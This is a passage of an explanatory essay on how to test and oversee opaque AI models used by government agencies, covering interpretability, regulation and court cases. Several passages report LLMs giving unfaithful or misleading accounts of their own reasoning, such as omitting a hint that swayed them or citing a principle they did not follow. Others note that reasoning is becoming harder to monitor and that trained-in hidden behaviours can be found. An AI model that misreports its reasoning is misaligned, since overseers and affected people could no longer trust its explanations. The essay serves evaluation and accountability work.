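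The main reply to Rudin is that partial explanations can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages from elsewhere, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training a version without many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on the original test to 88.6% but raised it to 69.0% on the web pages. Most of the online workers who saw explanations of both versions picked the one that did better on the web pages, even though its test accuracy was lower.

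In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although the fault was unusually easy to see and some students may have thought harder the second time they answered.

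These successes did not require every explanation to be faithful. Once LIME had highlighted "Posting", the researchers could confirm the fault by removing such words and testing again. A claimant who asks why a letter waited three weeks gets only the explanation of that one letter. If one explanation in ten is wrong, the office can still use the explanations to look for faults, but it should check each one before sending it to a claimant.

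### The model's own reasons

An LLM can explain its answer in words, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Explanations of this kind are the easiest to get and also the easiest to trust too much. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an LLM's written reasoning could leave out features of the prompt that had swayed its answer, such as a supposed expert's suggestion.

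In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that an explanation is faithful.

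Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A caseworker who sees only the answer and a short reason would therefore usually miss the hint's influence, even when the full reasoning acknowledges it.

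These rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. On the same cases, three methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair, since an explanation that omits one influence may be accurate about the others. But the omitted influence could be the one an agency most needs to know about. If a model marks a letter as less urgent because of the writer's foreign name, an explanation that mentions only the letter's missing date is inadequate, even if the date also affected the rating.

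Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that does not depend on planted hints. If a stated reason is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for instance of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and reason. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer to a slightly different description, first without the reason and then with it. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the reason removes:

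gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the stated reasons contained some information about how the models would answer. However, between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. For the leading models in the study, about 7% were highly misleading.

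GPT-5.2 gave a reasonable-sounding but misleading explanation for one of its choices. The model had to either let a car continue, which would kill four men, or make it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first answer could not have known that the model's choice wasn't based on that principle.

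Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's reason with one written by a model from another family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, which had the largest difference, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the reason. An agency that finds its LLM's rationales helpful may mostly be getting sensible commentary on the document.

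The descriptions in this study were much simpler than a real letter, and the results varied by subject. The average gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough for settings where the worst case matters.

The newest models could make it harder to tell whether an explanation shows how the model decided. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so agencies can't leave the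 testing to suppliers.

### Changing the stated reason

A stated reason often implies a prediction that an office can test. If an LLM says it rejected an application because the date was missing, adding the date should help. Rastogi (2026) tested such predictions on six small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Each model chose among several short profiles of things such as films, and named something missing from a profile it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the model to choose again.

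In one of the three sets of trials, the relevant sentence changed the model's choice significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did. In the other two, the difference was not significant. The clearest result was that the irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one the model had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, a tester could mistake the effect of any edit for proof that the model's reason was genuine.

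In a pilot, about 32% of the reasons that made a specific complaint described something as missing when it was in the profile. An office can catch these errors just by reading the document, without testing any edits.

Suppose the letters office's LLM does not flag the letter from the person who has been sleeping at a sister's and doesn't "see the point of carrying on", and the stated reason is that the writer has somewhere to stay. The office collects 200 letters left unflagged for the same stated reason and removes the mention of accommodation from each. The LLM now flags 60 of them. When the office instead removes an unrelated clause of similar length, the LLM flags 10. Accommodation seems to have changed the answer in about 50 of the 200 letters, and the stated reason is a poor account of the other 150. Those may have had several causes that were each enough on their own, or a cause missing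 from the stated reason.

The office should repeat each request several times, because an LLM's answer can change between runs even if the letter doesn't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence of faithfulness. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate, so if the office wants explanations, it should measure accuracy while asking for them.

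The LLM can suggest the edits itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, then checked whether the decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often. One form of instruction, built around rationales, produced smaller edits that were closer to what people considered important, but those edits changed the decision less often, so the explanations were more convincing but less faithful. In an earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), faithfulness varied so much by model and dataset that a good result on one task was weak evidence of faithfulness on another. An office that changes its LLM or starts sorting a new kind of document should therefore test the LLM's explanations again.

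### Looking inside the network

The remaining approach is to examine the network's internal states as it processes text. Much recent work is on neurons, small units that each combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. Researchers had long thought that most neurons were hopeless to interpret because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

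Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this view is largely mistaken. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the claim a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity he counts and how broadly he defines a job.

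Anthropic's research supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases.

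Understanding single neurons is far from enough to understand a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that one model's predictions became only slightly worse when just the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer were kept for each word or piece of a word. Even with this large reduction, a 200-word letter would involve at least 64,000 neuron activations in every layer. The number also grows with the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per word or word piece as the smallest.

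Researchers test an explanation based on a neuron by switching the neuron off and checking whether the output changes. For example, if an agency worries that an open model is flagging angry letters instead of urgent ones, a specialist could find neurons that respond to anger, switch them off, and run last year's letters again. If many flags disappear, the worry was probably justified. If few do, the result is less clear, because other neurons may have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

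In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. This suggests an agency could use neurons to look for a specific fault, but would probably do better to train a classifier for sorting letters.

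These experiments used models whose internal numbers are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on the leading companies' unpublished designs, though some of the methods probably do. A customer who rents an LLM could not apply them anyway. An agency that wants this kind of inspection has to run an open model and find specialists to examine it, or persuade its supplier to do the work. With any model, the agency's own staff can edit a few hundred letters and see which answers change.

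## What do governments require before an agency relies on an opaque model?

Few rules require an agency to run the checks described so far. The table compares five sets of rules as they stand in December 2026. Most require some testing but let the agency choose the test. None requires the agency to compare the model's labels with those of people who labelled the same texts blind, which is probably the most useful check.

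| Rules | Status | Do they cover a tool that only informs an official? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | In force since April 2025 | Yes, if its output is a "principal basis" for the decision | Mainly the agency; the public gets a list of uses |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Yes, for listed uses, unless the tool only does minor or preparatory work | Regulators and the agency; the public gets a register entry for most uses |
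| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Yes, if the decision draws strongly on its output | The person affected |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force, amended in June 2025 | Yes, if the decision is about a client | The public and the person affected |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Compulsory for central departments as a matter of policy | Yes, if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public | The public |

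### Tools that only inform an official

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced a memo from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026), Friedler and Selbst trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. This may be why the main requirements survived a change of president. These requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services.

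In August 2026 OPM used the "principal basis" test to free most AI in federal hiring from these requirements. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that even AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact, as long as an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job and still not be covered by the safeguards.

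The objection is a good one because, under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM's exemption also depends on an official actually reviewing the data independently, but an agency that claims the exemption no longer has to run the tests that could show whether the official does.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists high-risk uses, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping officials examine asylum applications. A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Tools that profile people can't use this exemption. An asylum ministry could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory work, but a lawyer could reply that the summary may leave out something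 that would decide the claim. A missed benefit letter can lead to a death, but a tool that sorts these letters by urgency may not be on the list at all, because it doesn't assess eligibility.

The GDPR gives people a right to information about decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This right can apply even when an official signs off on the final decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it.

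Canada's directive applies even to systems that only support a decision, but the decision must be an administrative one about a client, so the directive doesn't cover the analysis of consultation responses. The American and EU rules usually won't cover it either, because a summary of public opinion doesn't decide any one person's case.

Some rules also leave out the simplest transparent tools. M-25-21 does not apply to systems that follow only human-written rules, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. The word searches that NSF used to choose grants for cancellation would therefore probably not count as AI under the memo. A linear classifier with three learned weights would count, because the memo does not exempt systems for being simple. This gives agencies a reason to choose a word list regardless of how well it works. Canada's directive does cover rule-based systems, and Britain's register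 includes DWP's word search.

### A weak preference for readable models

One clause in M-25-21 favours transparent models. It says agencies' internal policies "should aim" to promote models that need less data and computing and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". An agency doesn't have to try such a model first or justify rejecting one.

Canada somewhat discourages opaque models through its impact questionnaire, in which a secret or hard-to-explain algorithm adds to the risk score. A high enough score brings stricter requirements. The British form has a box for the alternatives that a department considered. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for staff to interpret the output and use it properly, but it does not require a particular type of model.

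None of these goes as far as banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well, as Rudin proposes. They also don't adopt Rudin's weaker proposal to require reporting how accurate the interpretable methods are, which would take little effort.

### Explaining the procedure "actually applied"

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that people refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, the company cited trade secrecy.

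The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

Publishing the weights of a readable model wouldn't satisfy the ruling, because most people could not use them. But the agency could work out the explanation exactly. For example, the housing classifier gave a letter containing "eviction", "urgent" and "thank" a probability of 0.50, just too low for a flag. The office could tell the tenant that without the word "thank", the probability would have been 0.67 and staff would have read the letter early.

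With an LLM, the office would have to edit the letter and run the model again. Asking the LLM for its reasons would not be enough, because "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful to how the model produced its output.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. They can ask the agency what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is weaker in one respect, because an agency could reply that software summarised the interview and an official found the account inconsistent, without explaining how the software chose what to leave out. The right also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

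### What the rules say about the four checks

| Rules | Agreement with human readers | Error analysis | Bias analysis | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | No specific test; testing before use | Monitoring for harmful effects | Assessment of possible unlawful discrimination | Training for staff who interpret the output |
| AI Act | No specific test; a stated level of accuracy | Circumstances that may reduce accuracy | Examination of the data for likely bias | Output that staff can interpret; explanation on request |
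| GDPR ruling | None | None | None | Explanation of the procedure actually applied |
| Canada | No specific test; expert review of higher-impact systems | Monitoring of outcomes | Tests of the data and the model | Explanation of the decision |
| UK standard | Disclosure of any results | Disclosure of known risks | Disclosure of known risks | Description of the model |

Under M-25-21, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, with tests that reflect real conditions. If they can't see inside the model, they may send it queries and study the answers, or give test data to the supplier and get the results back. Giving the data to the supplier is weaker because the supplier runs the test. Agencies must also write an impact assessment. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official signs it to accept the risk. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's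 chief AI officer certifies them, but they must still follow these practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

The Biden memo was stricter about bias than the current one. It required agencies to look for discrimination and reduce it, tell the people affected, and let them opt out (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*). The current memo requires agencies to document possible effects on civil rights and to offer appeals. Langevin describes this as a move from broad human review to appeals, which is slightly too harsh, since the memo still calls for "timely human review" where appropriate. But people are unlikely to appeal if nobody tells them that software was involved.

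Langevin cites an earlier study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the lists of AI uses that the rules then required. The current memo also requires a public list, along with summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. It doesn't require agencies to publish their test results or impact assessments, and it gives the public no enforceable rights.

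In the EU, the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are not part of a product. That date also applies to migration and asylum, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines to work from before the duties began. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use when the duties begin.

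The amendments may make it easier for agencies to measure bias. To do so, an agency needs to know which letters come from which group, and data protection law can make that information hard to use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

Canada publishes the most. Departments must release the impact assessment and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, get a review from experts and publish it or a summary. When such a system helps a department deny someone a benefit, the department must explain the decision, including the main factors. At the two highest levels of impact, a person must make the final decision. The EU will have a public register of high-risk systems, but entries on asylum, migration and policing, where mistakes are among the most harmful, will go into a section that the public can't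 see.

### The public record for Consult

The British standard requires only disclosure. A department describes its tool on a form and publishes the answers, but the standard doesn't bar it from using the tool, whatever the test results. The record for *Consult*, published in May 2025, shows how much these disclosures can reveal.

The record names the model, GPT-4o, and describes each step, from judging whether a response agrees with a proposal to assigning themes. The code is open source, so outsiders can study the method, which they can't do with the asylum tool's unpublished instructions. The record explains why the team rejected BERTopic, a topic model that groups texts using neural embeddings. Users found its topics hard to understand and couldn't easily supply their own list, and it did poorly at assigning several topics to one response. Because BERTopic is partly opaque, the record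 doesn't show how well a fully transparent method would have worked.

The record compares Consult with human readers. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's answers counted as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time.

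The Incubator for AI concluded that one adviser had outperformed Consult and the other had performed comparably. But by these figures, both advisers did better than Consult by at least eight percentage points, which is more than chance is likely to explain with 600 responses. According to the record, the percentages give no credit for partial matches, so a fairer measure might have narrowed the gap. The Incubator deserves credit for publishing figures that let readers dispute its conclusion.

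The record provides little evidence on the other three checks. On errors, it states that Consult was more likely than people to treat answers as relevant, but it doesn't break down the wrong themes. It includes a more careful count of the advisers' mistakes, at 29 in 1,200 labelled responses. It lists bias as a risk but includes no measurement of it. It describes the model's workings as "opaque", and although Consult gives a reason for each label, the record includes no test of whether those reasons are faithful. The main safeguard is that officials can change the labels and should combine them with their own expertise. There is no appeals process, on the ground that Consult makes no decisions.

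The record lists no updates since it first appeared and still describes a tool in early development with a few test users. The larger tests, including the comparison of disabled and non-disabled people, are in separate evaluations, so someone who relied on the register alone would have an outdated picture of the tool.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting office, chose them partly by keyword. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its page about the case *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that the staff searched for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay" but not for "white" or "heterosexual".

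They also used ChatGPT. Evidence in the case showed that a staff member gave it short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to start with yes or no and fit in 120 characters, which left room for about 20 words of explanation. The instruction didn't define DEI, and almost any history of a minority relates to DEI at least slightly.

The Authors Guild, several scholarly societies and individual researchers sued in New York, in a separate case from the one brought by the University of California researchers. The government at first produced only 23 documents from NEH to explain the cancellations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Judge Colleen McMahon found this set incomplete and ordered the government to hand over DOGE's material too, including a shared spreadsheet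 central to the review. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January 2026, and she later ordered the release of 96 more that it had tried to withhold.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. They violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint, and they classified grants by race, sex and other traits without a legitimate reason. DOGE also had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. According to the Free Speech Center, McMahon rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

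So the court treated the model's classifications as the government's own. It didn't need to establish how ChatGPT had reached them, because the question and answers were enough evidence. An agency is still responsible for its reasons when software wrote them, even if nobody can tell how the software arrived at them.

The ruling is a limited guide to other uses of AI because it rested on viewpoint, equal treatment and DOGE's authority. The government would have lost even if the classifier had been perfectly accurate and readable. It appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending at the latest report. M-25-21 wouldn't have prevented the cancellations, since it came out in the same month and gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place.

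The plaintiffs could make their case because the prompts, answers and spreadsheet still existed. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* doesn't guarantee that agencies will keep such material. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer's status depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, and the agency may destroy some prompts and answers that are records as soon as it no longer needs them. For decisions about individuals, an agency would do better to keep the instruction, the exact text it sent, the model's version and the answer for as long as someone can bring a challenge.

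### Does human oversight work?

Most of these rules depend on an official noticing when the model is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. People often follow a model's bad advice and sometimes overrule its good advice. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because they make a faulty model look safe and shift the blame to whoever signed the decision.

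The evidence on text tools largely supports Green. Crowd-workers moved towards an LLM's labels even when they knew the labels came from AI, so the AI Act's requirement that overseers be aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system may not be enough. Asylum caseworkers reported only seven faulty summaries in four months, though thousands were probably faulty. In the Veterans Affairs contract review, many people inside the department couldn't see who was making the final decisions. But people do catch some errors, since two reviewers of the same Consult labels often made the same corrections.

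One reply to Green is that an agency can test its overseers just as it tests its model. Airports already test security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they watch. A benefits office could take 1,000 closed cases with known answers, including 100 that the model got wrong, and give them to caseworkers along with the model's output. Suppose the caseworkers correct 30 of the 100 errors but also overturn 40 of the 900 correct answers. The final decisions then contain 110 errors, ten more than if nobody had checked. Suppose the office then redesigns the screen so that staff read the letter before seeing the model's answer. If they now correct 70 errors and overturn 20 correct answers, the total falls to 50.

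This is more a version of what Green recommends than a rebuttal. Green recommends that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a model, and submit that justification for public review. None of the five sets of rules requires such evidence, although Canada's expert reviews could easily include it.

A test of how well people catch the model's errors has to resemble their real work. People watch more closely when one answer in ten is wrong than when one in fifty is, so a test with too many errors will overstate how well they do on the job. At a realistic rate of one in fifty, the office would need 5,000 cases to include 100 errors. It could mix the errors into the ordinary workload over several months and remove them before they affected anyone.

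The result would also help settle what legally counts as a principal basis for a decision. If caseworkers catch few of the model's errors, their review is not meaningfully independent, and the agency should apply the safeguards for a model that decides alone.
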